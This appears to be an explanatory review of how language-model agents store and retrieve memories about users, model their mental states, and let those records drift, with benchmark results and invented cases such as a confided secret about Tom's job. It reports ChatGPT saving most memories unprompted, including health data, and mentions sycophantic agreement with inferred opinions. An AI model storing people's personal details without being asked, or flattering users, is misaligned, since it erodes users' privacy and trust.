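# How language-model agents remember people and model their minds: drift, error, manipulation and privacy

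## What a language-model agent stores about people

A language-model agent is a large language model that runs in a loop, with tools and stored state, so that it can act over many steps or sessions. Personal assistants work this way, as do some tutoring programs, customer-service systems and characters in simulated worlds. An agent that meets the same people repeatedly usually keeps notes on them, such as a name, a diet, an unfinished project or a quarrel with a landlord. The notes are kept in a memory store, which holds text or data outside the model, and the software adds them to later prompts. What the agent can take into account about a person in a later session depends on which notes it saved and which of them the software retrieves.

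### Why a language model forgets

A language model holds information in its weights and its context window. The weights are numerical values, often billions of them, that training has adjusted. They hold general knowledge, such as grammar, history and how to write a cover letter. The context window is the text the model can process at once, measured in tokens (words or parts of words). A conversation adds text to the window but doesn't change the weights. When the session ends, the window empties, and the next session starts with the same weights.

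Retraining the model after every chat would in principle close the gap, but the survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model's parameters cannot change quickly. *The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the model's weights to the neocortex, which learns slowly and holds general knowledge, and an external store to the hippocampus, which quickly takes in particular events and keeps an index to them. The analogy is loose, but it gets the division of labour right.

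Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, a paper on a memory system of that name, argue that a bigger context window may seem a simpler solution but only postpones the problem. Months of conversation outgrow any window, and useful remarks end up far from where they matter. For example, a user mentions being vegetarian, spends hours on programming questions, then asks about dinner, and the model has to pick out one line about food from thousands of tokens about code. Larger windows weaken the first reason but not the second. DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, also raises the computing cost, since an agent that ran for years would have to reprocess its entire history at every step.

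Chhikara and colleagues also report their clearest gains over feeding in the whole conversation in token use and response time. Their system used over 90% fewer tokens and cut the 95th-percentile response time by 91%. These are the developers' own figures, from a test on ten conversations averaging about 26,000 tokens each. A conversation of that length fits several times over into the 128,000-token window that the paper gives for OpenAI's GPT-4. The results therefore help assess whether short notes can replace a full transcript while using fewer tokens and less time. They provide little evidence about histories too long for the window, which the system was designed to handle.

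### From a remark to a prompt

Four steps connect something a person says with its effect on the agent weeks later: writing, consolidation, retrieval, and use in the prompt.

At the writing step, the agent turns part of a conversation into a record. A language model usually chooses what to record, following an instruction to pick out whatever may be useful later. Hu and colleagues call this step formation and describe it as selective. The agent does not normally store the whole exchange word for word, so a person's phrasing, hesitation or reason for saying something may be lost within seconds.

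Consolidation means rewriting raw conversation or older records into shorter, more general records. It can merge duplicates, settle conflicts between old and new records, and discard information that seems to have little value. Some systems do this after each message, and others do it overnight in the background.

Retrieval is necessary because the store soon holds more text than a prompt should contain. The software compares the current situation with the stored records and selects a few. It usually does this with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine of the angle between two lists measures how alike they are, so the software can find a record about vegetarianism when given a question about dinner, even if the two share no words.

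Then the software places the selected records in the prompt beside the new message, and the model writes its answer. Hu and colleagues put this last step into a formula:

action = π(o, m, Q)

Here π is the agent's policy (the model together with the way the software runs it), o is what the agent currently observes, Q is the task, and m is the retrieved memory. The full store does not appear in the formula. If one record contains a claim and another its caveat, and retrieval picks only the first, the caveat does not affect the answer.

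Some agents retrieve stored information once, at the start of a task, while others retrieve it at every turn.

### Episodic, semantic and procedural memory

Research on agents borrows terms for memory from psychology. In 1972 the psychologist Endel Tulving distinguished episodic memory, which concerns events in a person's own past, from semantic memory, which concerns facts. In DeChant's example, recalling a trip to Paris uses episodic memory, and recalling that Paris is the capital of France uses semantic memory. Semantic memory can also be personal, as when people know which city they were born in without remembering their birth. The third kind, procedural memory, is memory of how to do something, such as ride a bicycle.

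All three have counterparts in an agent's store. "On 3 March Ana asked for a restaurant without meat on the menu" is an episodic record, a stored account of a particular event. "Ana is a vegetarian" is a semantic record, and a reusable script for booking tables is a procedural one. Consolidation often turns episodic records into semantic ones. For example, three requests in March for meatless restaurants become one line about Ana's diet. That line is shorter and easier to use, but it no longer shows that it rests on three requests, which Ana may have made for a friend.

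Whether a machine can have episodic memory depends on the definition. Tulving described recollection as "mental time travel", a conscious awareness of the past with a felt quality, and on that account some psychologists and philosophers deny that even animals have it. A second, behavioural definition counts any memory that combines what happened, where and when. DeChant cites experiments on scrub jays, which behaved as if they remembered which food they had hidden, where, and how long ago. The experimenters could establish this without knowing what, if anything, remembering is like for a jay. An agent's log entry meets the same definition if it records an event, its date, a participant and the chat in which it took place. Calling the entry an episodic record does not imply that the agent relives the conversation.

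### Three designs

Much of the current practice goes back to *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023), which simulated a small town of 25 characters, each run by the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Each character had a "memory stream", a long list of records in plain English, each marked with the times it was created and last retrieved. Most records were observations, such as that Maria Lopez was studying for a chemistry test over coffee. When enough important events had accumulated, which happened two or three times per simulated day, the software gave the model the 100 most recent records and prompted it for three high-level questions that those records could answer. The software then retrieved records relevant to each question, and the model drew conclusions from them, citing the supporting records by number. These conclusions, called reflections, were added to the stream,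 where later reflections could build on them.

Reflections changed how the characters treated one another. When asked whom he would like to spend an hour with, the character Klaus Mueller at first named Wolfgang, a dormitory neighbour he met often but only in passing. He chose Maria once the stream included reflections, which had generalised from many entries that he and Maria both cared about research. Park and colleagues also found characters that failed to retrieve the right record or added invented details to a true one.

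*Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), a review of memory systems, reports that most retrieval-based memories still score their records in the same way, and that the memory files of current coding agents follow the same principle of letting the agent manage its own memory.

Mem0 stores shorter records. After each pair of messages, a model reads the pair, a running summary of the conversation and the ten preceding messages, then extracts a few candidate facts. For each candidate, the system retrieves the ten most similar stored facts and has the model choose whether to add the new fact, update an old one with further detail, delete an old one that the new fact contradicts, or do nothing. ChatGPT's saved memories are similar short statements about the user. Mem0 differs most from the memory stream in how it handles deletion. The stream keeps a reflection alongside the observations it came from,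 so a later reader can go back to them, whereas the basic version of Mem0 removes a contradicted fact from the store. In a second version, Chhikara and colleagues store facts as a graph, in which "Alice" and "San Francisco" are nodes and "lives in" is the link between them. This version marks an outdated link as invalid but keeps it, so the model can still reason about how things used to be.

OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs on its owner's computer and talks to the owner through messaging apps, keeps its memory in ordinary text files. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the most widely deployed agent of its kind in early 2026 and cites a count of over 220,000 installations. According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, USER.md holds stable preferences, communication style, relationships and current projects, while MEMORY.md holds other lasting facts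 and decisions. Both load at the start of every session. Running observations go into a dated note for each day, and the agent has to search for all but the most recent notes. A background process called "dreaming" scores material from the daily notes and moves what qualifies into MEMORY.md. The owner can read any of these files in a text editor.

OpenClaw's *USER template*, one template for USER.md, has fields for a name, pronouns and a time zone, followed by open questions on what the person cares about, what annoys them and what makes them laugh. It also warns the agent that "you're learning about a person, not building a dossier". Current instructions ask for entries in the form of commands because, according to OpenClaw's *Memory architecture*, models tend to stop applying a preference after a few turns if it is merely in the context, and a directive close to the question works better.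 So a remark that long emails are tiring becomes "Keep emails short." The command is easier to follow, but it leaves out who found what tiring, and when. An earlier edition of OpenClaw's overview required each entry to have an observation date and a label, active or superseded. The current edition drops both from USER.md, has the agent overwrite changed preferences, and leaves useful history to the daily notes.

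Several people can share one OpenClaw installation. OpenClaw's *User model* allows each person to have a personal USER.md file in addition to a common one. A session loads only one personal file, normally that of the person responsible for the session, even when someone else in the conversation is typing.

### How a score picks one record over another

When a store holds thousands of records, the retrieval rule decides which of them matter. Park and colleagues rank every record in the stream by a weighted sum:

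score = w₁ × recency + w₂ × importance + w₃ × relevance

Recency starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.995 for every hour of simulated time since the software last retrieved the record, so it halves in about 138 hours. A language model rates importance once, when the agent writes the record, as a whole number from 1 (such as brushing one's teeth) to 10 (such as a break-up or a college acceptance). Cleaning a room got a 2, and asking a crush on a date got an 8. Relevance is the cosine similarity between the record and the current situation. Because the three quantities have different ranges, the software rescales each one to run from 0, for the lowest value among the records, to 1, for the highest. Park and colleagues set all three weights to 1. The software adds the top-ranked records to the prompt until the space runs out.

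In an invented example, a user asks an assistant to book a restaurant, and the assistant has two conflicting records to draw on. Ten weeks ago it noted that the user likes the lamb at a Turkish restaurant, and it has retrieved that record for many dinner plans since, most recently yesterday. Three weeks ago it noted that the user has stopped eating meat, and it has not retrieved that record since. The model rated the importance of the lamb at 4 and of the change of diet at 7. The store is large enough for importance to span the full range from 1 to 10 and for recency to run from almost 0 to 1. The table gives the rescaled relevance values.

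| Record | Hours since last retrieval | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes the lamb at the Turkish restaurant | 24 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 2.02 |
| Has stopped eating meat | 504 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 1.65 |

The record about lamb scores higher than the one about the change of diet, although the latter is newer, more important and closer to the question. This happens only because recency is measured from the last time a record was retrieved. If it were measured from the date of writing, the lamb record's recency would be practically zero after ten weeks, its score would fall to 1.13, and the change of diet would score higher.

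Retrieving a record also resets its recency score. With these numbers, the record about lamb stays ahead as long as the software retrieves it for a dinner question at least every six days or so, while the recency score of the record about meat keeps falling. A record that the software retrieves often therefore stays easy to retrieve, whether or not it is still true.

This effect is limited because recency contributes at most one point out of three. A record that leads another by more than one point on importance and relevance combined will rank higher, no matter how long ago it was last retrieved. If the prompt has room for both records, it includes both, their recency scores reset, and the model at least receives both sides of the contradiction. The problem arises when space is limited and one record repeatedly displaces the other.

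Later systems combine the scores differently. OpenClaw multiplies relevance by a recency factor that halves every 30 days and by an importance factor. One very small factor can therefore give a record a low score even if it does well on everything else, which cannot happen in a sum with equal weights. Frequent recall also matters in OpenClaw, but as one of the signals that decide whether dreaming promotes a note to MEMORY.md, rather than as part of the search score. Once promoted, the note loads at the start of every session without a search. To prevent one form of runaway repetition, OpenClaw marks recalled text so that the system does not store it again as a new fact.

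### Other people's minds, and an invented case

Many of the things worth noting about people concern their mental states. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, knowledge and feelings to others and to predict their behaviour from them. The best-known test of it is the Sally-Anne test, which the psychologists Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith used with children in 1985. A doll called Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and another doll, Anne, moves it to a box. The experimenter then asks the child where Sally will look for her marble when she returns. The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the move, but children below about four tend to point to the box. To answer correctly, a child has to keep track of both the marble's location and Sally's mistaken belief about it. A memory store containing only the line "The marble is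 in the box" would be accurate but would not help an agent answer the question, because it leaves out what Sally believes.

In an invented example, Maya and her brother Tom share a household assistant. Maya tells it, "I think Tom might be leaving his job. Don't mention it, he doesn't know I know." The assistant stores one record: "Tom is leaving his job."

The record omits Maya's doubt. She said "I think" and "might", but her claim is stored as plain fact. (By the end she speaks of knowing, which might lead a model that extracts facts to drop the hedge.) The record omits the speaker, so it does not show that the claim came from Maya and that Tom never made it. Her request for silence, the only part of the message that told the assistant how to behave, is missing too. The record also omits what Tom does not know. In this respect Maya's remark is harder than the Sally-Anne test, which involves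 tracking Sally's wrong belief about a marble. To respect Maya's wishes, an assistant would have to track what Tom does not know about what Maya knows.

None of the three designs forces this outcome. A memory stream or a text file could hold "Maya suspects that Tom may leave his job; do not raise it with him, he is unaware that she suspects." In Mem0's graph, a link between Tom and a job has no natural place for Maya's doubt, which would have to go into the accompanying metadata. When a note affects later behaviour, OpenClaw advises its agents to record what they should avoid doing, and to record the note's source if that bears on trust or authority. But the writing step favours short, self-contained statements such as "Tom is leaving his job." That sentence would also be easily retrieved, because a model would probably rate a job change as important and the sentence closely matches any question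 about Tom's work, money or summer plans, including a question from Tom.

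## How stored records become a model of someone's mind

Suppose a user writes to an assistant, "Can you check this contract again? I'm sure I've missed something." The assistant could save that on 4 May the user asked for a second check and said they were sure they had missed something. It could instead save that the user is a perfectionist, or that the user believes the contract contains an error.

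The entry for 4 May records what the user said. It is wrong only if the user never sent the message, and later events cannot change that. "The user is a perfectionist" ascribes an attribute, a lasting feature such as an age, an occupation or a temperament. One message is weak evidence for it, and no single later message would refute it. "The user believes the contract contains an error" is a mental-state record, a stored sentence about what a person wants, believes, intends, knows or feels. It has a topic and a date. Because it describes the user's view of the contract, it can be true even if the contract is flawless, and it can stop being true within the hour, once the second check finds no error.

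A user's belief and a user's attribute look much the same in a memory store, as short sentences with the user as their subject, but they call for different treatment. An assistant that has stored the belief should ask what the user thinks is missing, while one that has stored the attribute may double-check everything it sends for years. The sentences the assistant keeps become part of its user model, which is everything an agent holds or infers about a person and uses to decide how to treat them. A few lines of text can serve as a user model if the language model reads them before it answers, even if no component of the software has that name.

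### What one person thinks another knows

Mental states can also be about other mental states. Maya's suspicion that Tom may leave his job is first-order because it is about a job, while her belief about what Tom knows is second-order because it is about his mind.

Keeping a secret depends on second-order records, which describe what one person knows or believes about another person's mind. Suppose Maya has confided to the household assistant that she suspects Tom is leaving his job, and the assistant follows a simple rule never to tell people facts they don't already know. When Tom asks for help planning his summer budget, the rule lets the assistant mention his leaving, because if he is leaving, he already knows it. Tom then learns that someone has been discussing his job, and Maya's suspicion, which she wanted to hide, may be exposed. To protect her, the assistant needs a record that Tom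 does not know she suspects. It has only her word for that, so the most careful record is that Maya thinks Tom does not know she suspects.

*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a compact notation for such cases. Its "perspective records" hold a piece of information, the people whose own beliefs it changed, and who was aware of whose access to it. An arrow stands for one-sided awareness, so "Maya → Tom" would mean that Maya knows Tom has the information while Tom is unaware that she knows. A program can work out from this record what Maya thinks Tom has in mind, but the record doesn't support any answer about what Tom thinks Maya has in mind. Maya asked the assistant to respect this asymmetry, which a plain list of the people who know (Maya, Tom) would lose.

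### What ChatGPT recorded about its users

Outside researchers can rarely see what a commercial assistant stores. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, got the data from users. Eighty regular ChatGPT users from the survey platform Prolific used their right under European data-protection law (the GDPR) to get a copy of the data the company held on them, then donated it to the study. Nearly three-quarters were men, and most were in Europe or the United States. ChatGPT saves its memories through an internal tool that leaves an entry in the export, so the researchers could trace each memory to the message that triggered it. They found 2,050 memories from 65 of the 80 users. In the conversations that produced any memories, about one user message in eleven led to one.

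Users rarely asked ChatGPT to store these memories. The researchers searched the triggering messages for expressions such as "remember", "note that", "save" and "forget", and found a request in 84 cases, or 4%. They conclude that ChatGPT created the other 96% unilaterally, but their search could have missed some requests, since people can ask in other words, and the listed expressions are English although 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages. The true share of requested memories may well be higher than 4%, but it would have to be many times higher for most memories to have been requested. OpenAI's help page says that ChatGPT may save useful details without being told to.

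Dash and colleagues then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label the content of every memory. It found some mental state in 52% of them. The table breaks those memories down by category, and the shares add up to more than 100% because one memory can fall into several categories.

| Mental state | Share of the memories with mental-state content | Example of a memory, in paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Desire | 73% | Strongly wishes to make meaningful changes in his life |
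| Intention | 16% | Wants to focus on better self-regulation |
| Emotion | 14% | Feels lonely at times despite friends and family |
| Belief | 11% | Relies on ChatGPT's advice because doctors are hard to reach and money is short |
| Knowledge | 7% | Did not know what a Gantt chart was, and has now learned |
| Perception | 7% | Finds that marijuana slows them down |
| Non-literal meaning | 2% | Compares their own hair to a basket of bananas |

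The category of desire includes ordinary preferences, so the 52% probably contains many everyday tastes as well as notes on loneliness or fear of failure. The boundaries between categories are also unclear. The example of an intention reads like a desire, and the example of a belief describes a person's circumstances more than their beliefs. Two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand and matched GPT-4o 93% of the time on average, which suggests that the model applied the scheme as intended, but not that the scheme defines the categories well.

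Of all 2,050 memories, about 38% record a desire, 6% a belief and 4% something a person knows or doesn't know. ChatGPT noted what people want far more often than what they believe, which an agent would need to know to spot a misunderstanding. Dash and colleagues see a preference for lasting states over passing ones, consistent with OpenAI's stated aim of leaving out short-lived details.

GPT-4o also classified 28% of the memories as containing personal data under the GDPR's definition. It classified 7% as containing data from the law's specially protected categories, most often health data, although OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unprompted. These two figures are less reliable than the 52%. On a sample of 100 memories, two researchers agreed 88% of the time on what counted as personal data, but the model's labels matched theirs only 74% of the time.

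### Why 84% word overlap is not 84% accuracy

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* reports that 84% of memories are "directly grounded" in what users wrote, which is its best-known figure on accuracy. The figure is based on word overlap, the share of a memory's words that also occur in the user's text. This measure can miss what a memory leaves out. The memory "Tom is leaving his job" omits the doubt and the request in Maya's message to the household assistant, but it scores 80% because every word except "is" occurs in that message. If the rest of her chat history is included, where "is" surely occurs somewhere, the memory scores 100%.

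The overlap rises with the amount of text compared. Dash and colleagues found 47% when they compared memories with the triggering message alone, 63% with the user's earlier messages in the same conversation added, 70% with earlier memories from that conversation, and 84% with the user's full history. Old memories may influence new ones, as they suggest, but a longer text also contains more of any sentence's words by chance.

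A separate check comes closer to measuring faithfulness. GPT-4o read each memory beside the user's full history and rated how well the history supported it:

| Rating | Share of memories |
|---|---|
| Stated directly, or paraphrased | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% |

About one memory in seven is an inference, and roughly one in eleven has weak support or none, though some ratings were low because the judge could not see files that users had uploaded. One person wrote, "Give me bands like Nirvana," and ChatGPT saved that the user likes Nirvana. The guess is reasonable, but the person might have been shopping for a present. Another asked for cheap meals that give more energy, and ChatGPT saved that the user wants to improve their energy levels through diet. In both cases, ChatGPT inferred what the person wants from what they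 said.

GPT-4o, the judge, is also the model the participants had chatted with, so it may tend to make the same kinds of inferences that produced the memories. Two of the researchers rated 50 memories themselves and agreed with GPT-4o about 94% of the time, which partly reduces this concern.

Dash and colleagues also tested whether people could avoid such inferences. They used open models to rewrite messages, so that "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" became a question about strategies for quitting cannabis. GPT-4o rated nearly all of the 36 rewrites less revealing than the originals, and ChatGPT's answers stayed similar. Much of a mental-state record comes from how a person phrased their requests, and the assistant often doesn't need that information to help.

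### What a person believed before

People change their minds, so a stored belief can become outdated. Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026), in *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, built DToM-Track to test whether language models can follow such changes. They had a Llama model play both parts in short conversations. Before each line, the speaker produced a thought that the other speaker could not see, so each knew things the other didn't. The researchers planned who would change their mind and at which turn. In one conversation, Alex wants a restaurant table and assumes he can book for the same day. At turn 4, he learns that the restaurant requires 24 hours' notice.

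Some questions ask what Alex believed before the change, what he believes after it, and when he changed his mind. Others test more familiar skills, such as inferring what one speaker thinks the other believes. The 5,794 questions cover intentions, desires, emotions and knowledge as well as beliefs. Each has four possible answers, so random guessing would score about 25%. The table shows the average score of six models and the score of the best overall, Llama 3.3-70B.

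| What the question asks | Questions | Six-model average | Llama 3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the belief changed | 591 | 67.5% | 76.1% |
| The belief after the change | 527 | 63.9% | 71.3% |
| The belief at a given turn | 1,807 | 50.1% | 65.5% |
| What one speaker thinks the other believes | 768 | 47.2% | 62.0% |
| What a speaker wrongly assumed | 1,761 | 44.7% | 59.2% |
| The belief before the change | 340 | 27.7% | 40.9% |

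The models usually identified what a person believes now and when that belief began, but they did barely better than chance at identifying what the person had believed earlier. Two small Llama models scored 12.1% and 15.6%, much worse than chance, which suggests that they favored a particular wrong answer. In the published example, one of the wrong options for Alex's earlier belief is the belief he holds after the correction, and a tendency to choose that option would explain the low scores. Nguyen and colleagues compare the pattern to recency and interference effects in human memory, where new information makes older information harder to recall.

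The full conversation was in the prompt throughout, so the models had not lost the text. A memory store can make the problem worse if it drops outdated entries, as Mem0's basic version and OpenClaw's USER.md do. The earlier belief may then survive only in old notes, or not at all. This matters when someone has acted on that belief. If Alex told his parents on Monday that dinner was that evening, an assistant that has only his current belief on record cannot tell whether he was mistaken or lying.

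A language model wrote the test's conversations, and language models filtered its questions. Changes of mind come with cues such as "Actually" or "Wait", which may make them easier to find than in real conversation. The test doesn't compare the models with people, and none of the six models is a frontier model of 2026. The other five were Mistral Large, Ministral-14B, GPT-4o-mini and two smaller Llamas.

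Newer work only partly fills this gap. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) tested three models, also small and open, on DynToM, another test of mental states that change over time. Each question offers seven or eight answers. The best model scored 39.9% with worked examples in the prompt, and another, GPT-oss-20B, stayed close to chance.

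You and colleagues did test frontier models, on beliefs about beliefs. They argue that older tests of this skill are often easier than they look. If Amy, Ben, Carol and Dan all watch someone move a cake, then a question about where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is has the same answer as a question about Dan alone. They therefore count the separate events that a question depends on:

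r = number of distinct events among s₁, s₂, …, sₖ

Here k is the number of people in the chain, and sⱼ is the latest event that settles the belief of the first j people. In the cake example, k is 4 but r is 1. You et al. wrote 1,000 questions in which r equals k, so each layer of belief depends on a different event. With no special prompting, four frontier models averaged 73.5% on first-order questions, 44.6% on second-order, 43.6% on third-order and 20.0% on fourth-order. GPT-6 Sol did best, with 92.0% on first-order questions and 62.0% on second-order. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 69.5% and 33.0%.

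Maya's secret involves second- and third-order beliefs, and these models got most questions about such beliefs wrong. People also found the questions hard. In a small pilot, participants who could not reread the stories got 33.3% right overall. Neither this study nor DToM-Track tested a 2026 frontier model on what someone believed before a correction, so it is unclear whether the widest gap in the table has closed.

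In one remedy from the same work, a language model reads a story once and writes down perspective records, and an ordinary program then answers every question from them. On 500 of the questions, this raised average accuracy to 76.6%, compared with about 55% for step-by-step reasoning. The program makes no errors of its own, so the remaining errors come mostly from records the model wrote incorrectly. The stories are short and each tracks a few definite facts, so the result doesn't show whether a model could write equally clean records from months of family chat.

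### Inferring a mental state and acting on it

An agent can also draw the right conclusion about a person and then fail to use it. *SimpleToM* (2024), a test by Yuling Gu, Oyvind Tafjord and colleagues, measures this gap. Each of its short stories includes a fact that a character has no way of knowing. In an invented story of the same form, the milk in a sealed carton is sour, and Ana takes the carton to the till. Three questions follow: Does Ana know the milk is sour? Will she pay or complain? Would paying be reasonable?

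Gu's team found a wide gap between the first question and the other two in the frontier models of the time. Saxena and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 on small open models. Llama-3.1-8B recognised what the character knew in 99.4% of stories but correctly predicted what the character would do in only 28.9%. Guessing between the two possible answers would have given 50%. The model most likely answered as if Ana knew what the reader knows, even though it had just correctly stated that she doesn't.

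A simple reminder of the character's mental state raised the score from 28.9% to 63.2%. This is encouraging for agents with memory, because retrieving a mental-state record also puts that information in the model's context when it has to act. However, the improvement wasn't general. Worked examples improved Llama's predictions of behaviour to 66.0%, but its judgments of whether the behaviour was reasonable fell from 26.2% to 14.0%.

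The gap also appears in practical help and in newer models. *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 390 cases in which a user makes a request based on a mistaken belief. In one, a user sees an error message about a missing software package and asks the agent to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different environment. If the agent does as the user asks, the error will remain.

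Ruan and colleagues first asked each model to describe the user's belief and to give a solution in separate calls. Then they asked it to infer the belief and use it in the solution in a single call. GPT-5.6 Sol's solutions scored 13 points higher on average in the single call, and its score on software problems rose from 24.0 to 39.3. Claude Sonnet 5 improved in three of four subject areas but got worse in the fourth, personal preferences. Step-by-step reasoning that didn't mention the user's mind helped GPT-5.6 Sol far less, so longer reasoning alone doesn't explain the gain. Part of the gain may come from better inference, since most models also described the user's belief more accurately in the single call. A language model did the scoring, and human experts agreed closely with it on a sample.

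Models' internal activity provides similar evidence. *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) studied messages in which people share something they have made, such as a birdhouse, and want either recognition or criticism. Kwon trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell which the sender wanted just before the model replies. The probe succeeded almost perfectly in all six open models tested, even on wordings it had not seen in training. Yet three of the models respected the wish for recognition only 57% to 65% of the time, and otherwise gave unrequested feedback. The other three respected it 82% to 93% of the time.

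Telling one of the weaker models explicitly what the sender wanted raised its score from 65% to 93%, while telling it vaguely to consider what the person is looking for lowered the score to 45%. This suggests that a stored record such as "Wants recognition for the birdhouse, no critique" is more useful than a general reminder to be considerate. Kwon, an independent researcher working alone, used small models and mostly tested one pair of intentions, wanting recognition and wanting criticism. Attempts to steer the replies through the same internal signal worked for that pair but failed for another, wanting support and wanting help.

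An agent that gets better at using the mental states it infers does not always serve the user better. If it has inferred a user's opinions, it can use them to correct a misunderstanding, or it can just agree with those opinions, which is a form of sycophancy.

### Keeping a guess open to revision

If mental-state records are often inferences, a store should treat them as inferences. In *Mind Modeling*, Gena (2026) proposes a user model made of explicit hypotheses about a person's beliefs, goals, intentions, emotions and knowledge, each with a stated degree of confidence. Gena contrasts this with profiling, which infers a preference or trait directly from behaviour. Mind modeling treats behaviour as evidence, and the same behaviour can support several explanations.

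Gena's example is a robot that helps an elderly person with daily medication. During a routine check-in the person hesitates and doesn't mention the medicine. A profiling system might note low adherence. The robot instead keeps three hypotheses, each with its own confidence: the person believes they have already taken it, the person has forgotten or is unsure, or the person is avoiding the subject. A low-risk action fits all three, so the robot asks, admitting that it may be mistaken, whether they have taken the medicine today. The answer changes the confidence in each hypothesis, and the cycle starts again. Gena writes the update as

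mₜ₊₁ = U(mₜ, Eₜ, sₜ)

where m is the set of hypotheses about the user, E the new evidence, s the system's own state, and U the rule for revising. The framework leaves U open, and Gena offers no experiment to show that it works. Gena also lists its dangers: reading too much into behaviour, intruding on privacy, and placing more confidence in a guess than it deserves.

*Don't Box Me In* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a dialogue agent whose memory separates observed evidence, such as stated preferences and events, from inferred beliefs, desires and intentions. After each turn, a model proposes adding, revising or withdrawing an entry and estimates how reliable each change would be. The software makes only the changes whose estimated reliability clears a threshold. On a benchmark of simulated social encounters, the agent's overall score rose from 3.56 to 3.80 with one model and from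 3.67 to 3.82 with another. These gains are small, and the agent also adapts to cultural styles of communication, so the scores don't measure the memory's contribution alone.

Whatever the scores, separating evidence from inference lets an agent check an inference that a person disputes. If the person says, "I never said that," the agent can check the evidence and drop the inference, whereas it would have nothing to check if it had kept only the inference.

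### Counting one remark three times

Probability theory gives a standard for how far one remark should move a belief. Suppose the household assistant starts with a probability of 0.2 that Tom wants to leave his job. Tom then says, "I can't face another year of this." Assume that people who want to leave are twice as likely to say such a thing as people who don't. This factor of 2 is the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule is simplest in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

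new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A probability of 0.2 corresponds to odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. Tom's remark doubles the odds to 0.5, which is a probability of 0.5 / 1.5, or about 0.33. The assistant should now think it somewhat more likely than before that Tom wants to leave, but still less likely than not.

Agents with memory easily end up with several copies of one remark. The assistant may have Tom's original remark in a daily note, a summary of the evening that mentions his frustration at work, and a reflection that he seems unhappy in his job. All three match a question about Tom's plans, so the software may retrieve all three. If the assistant treats them as separate pieces of evidence, it doubles the odds that he wants to leave once for each record. The odds become 0.25 × 8 = 2, a probability of 0.67, so a single remark has moved the assistant from thinking Tom probably wants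 to stay to thinking he probably wants to leave.

The second and third factors are wrong. Given the original remark, the summary and the reflection would exist whether or not Tom wants to leave, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should leave the probability unchanged. Three remarks made on separate occasions, however, could justify a probability near 0.67, or a lower one if all three came from the same bad week.

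An agent that keeps its notes in plain English doesn't do this calculation. It writes an answer from a prompt containing three sentences that all support the same conclusion. A check for duplicates may miss them because their wording differs. The characters in *Generative Agents* had a partial safeguard, because each reflection cited the records behind it, and software could trace those citations and detect that they all led back to the same dinner.

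### Whether models understand minds at all

Researchers disagree about whether language models have theory of mind. In 2023 Michal Kosinski argued that it may have emerged spontaneously, and Tomer Ullman reported that models fail after trivial changes to the tests. Nguyen and colleagues cite both, along with later results on either side. Sceptics object that models match patterns. Stories like the one about Sally's marble are common in training text, so a model may have learned how they usually end without keeping track of what anyone believes.

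An audit by You and colleagues of Hi-ToM, a well-known test of beliefs about beliefs, strengthens this objection. Only 2.5% of the test's fourth-order questions depend on four separate events. In 85% of them, the right answer is also the answer to a simpler question or the object's real location. A high score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a model can track four minds. But people can use the same shortcuts. On the fourth-order questions, human participants got 41.7% right when a shortcut was available and 6.7% when it wasn't. If succeeding through shortcuts shows that models lack theory of mind, the same reasoning applies to people.

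Kwon's results are evidence against the crudest version of the objection. A classifier given only the words of a message could not tell wishes for recognition from wishes for criticism when the wording was new, but a probe of the model's internal activity could. So the models compute something beyond vocabulary. That falls well short of understanding a person, and researchers don't agree on how people understand each other's minds either. Gena reviews three accounts: people apply an informal theory of how minds work, simulate the other person's thinking, or perceive some mental states directly. Until researchers settle how people do it, it is hard to say whether a model does the same.

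Much of the practical concern about an agent with a memory doesn't depend on the answer, because a stored claim about someone's mind changes what the agent does whether or not the model understands the claim. Ruan and colleagues tested this by giving models descriptions of users' beliefs and backgrounds. Correct descriptions generally led to better solutions, while descriptions of other users led to worse ones, on average, in every model they tried.

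The dispute still matters despite this reply. If models rely on familiar patterns, their attributions should be least reliable for people and situations that don't fit those patterns, which are the cases a user has most reason to check. But a line such as "User likes Nirvana" will shape the music an assistant suggests for as long as it stays in the store, however well the model understands what it means to like a band.

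## How memories drift away from what a person said

An agent's memory of a person drifts when its content changes without new evidence to justify the change. This often happens when consolidation rewrites a record, but drift can also begin with the first write, if the agent records more than the person said.

Drift is easy to confuse with other mismatches between an agent's memory and the person it describes. In an invented example, Priya tells her assistant, "I'm thinking of taking up the cello next year," and the assistant stores exactly that. The table lists five things that could happen next.

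| What happens next | What the store then holds | Name |
|---|---|---|
| A nightly rewrite shortens the record, although Priya hasn't mentioned the cello again | "Priya is learning the cello" | Drift |
| Priya says she had her first lesson on Tuesday, and the assistant revises the record | "Priya is learning the cello" | Legitimate updating |
| Priya takes lessons for a year and gives up, but the revised record stays as it was | "Priya is learning the cello" | Staleness |
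| The software deletes the record to save space | Nothing about the cello | Forgetting |
| The model adds a detail with no basis in any conversation | "Priya's father was a cellist" | Invention |

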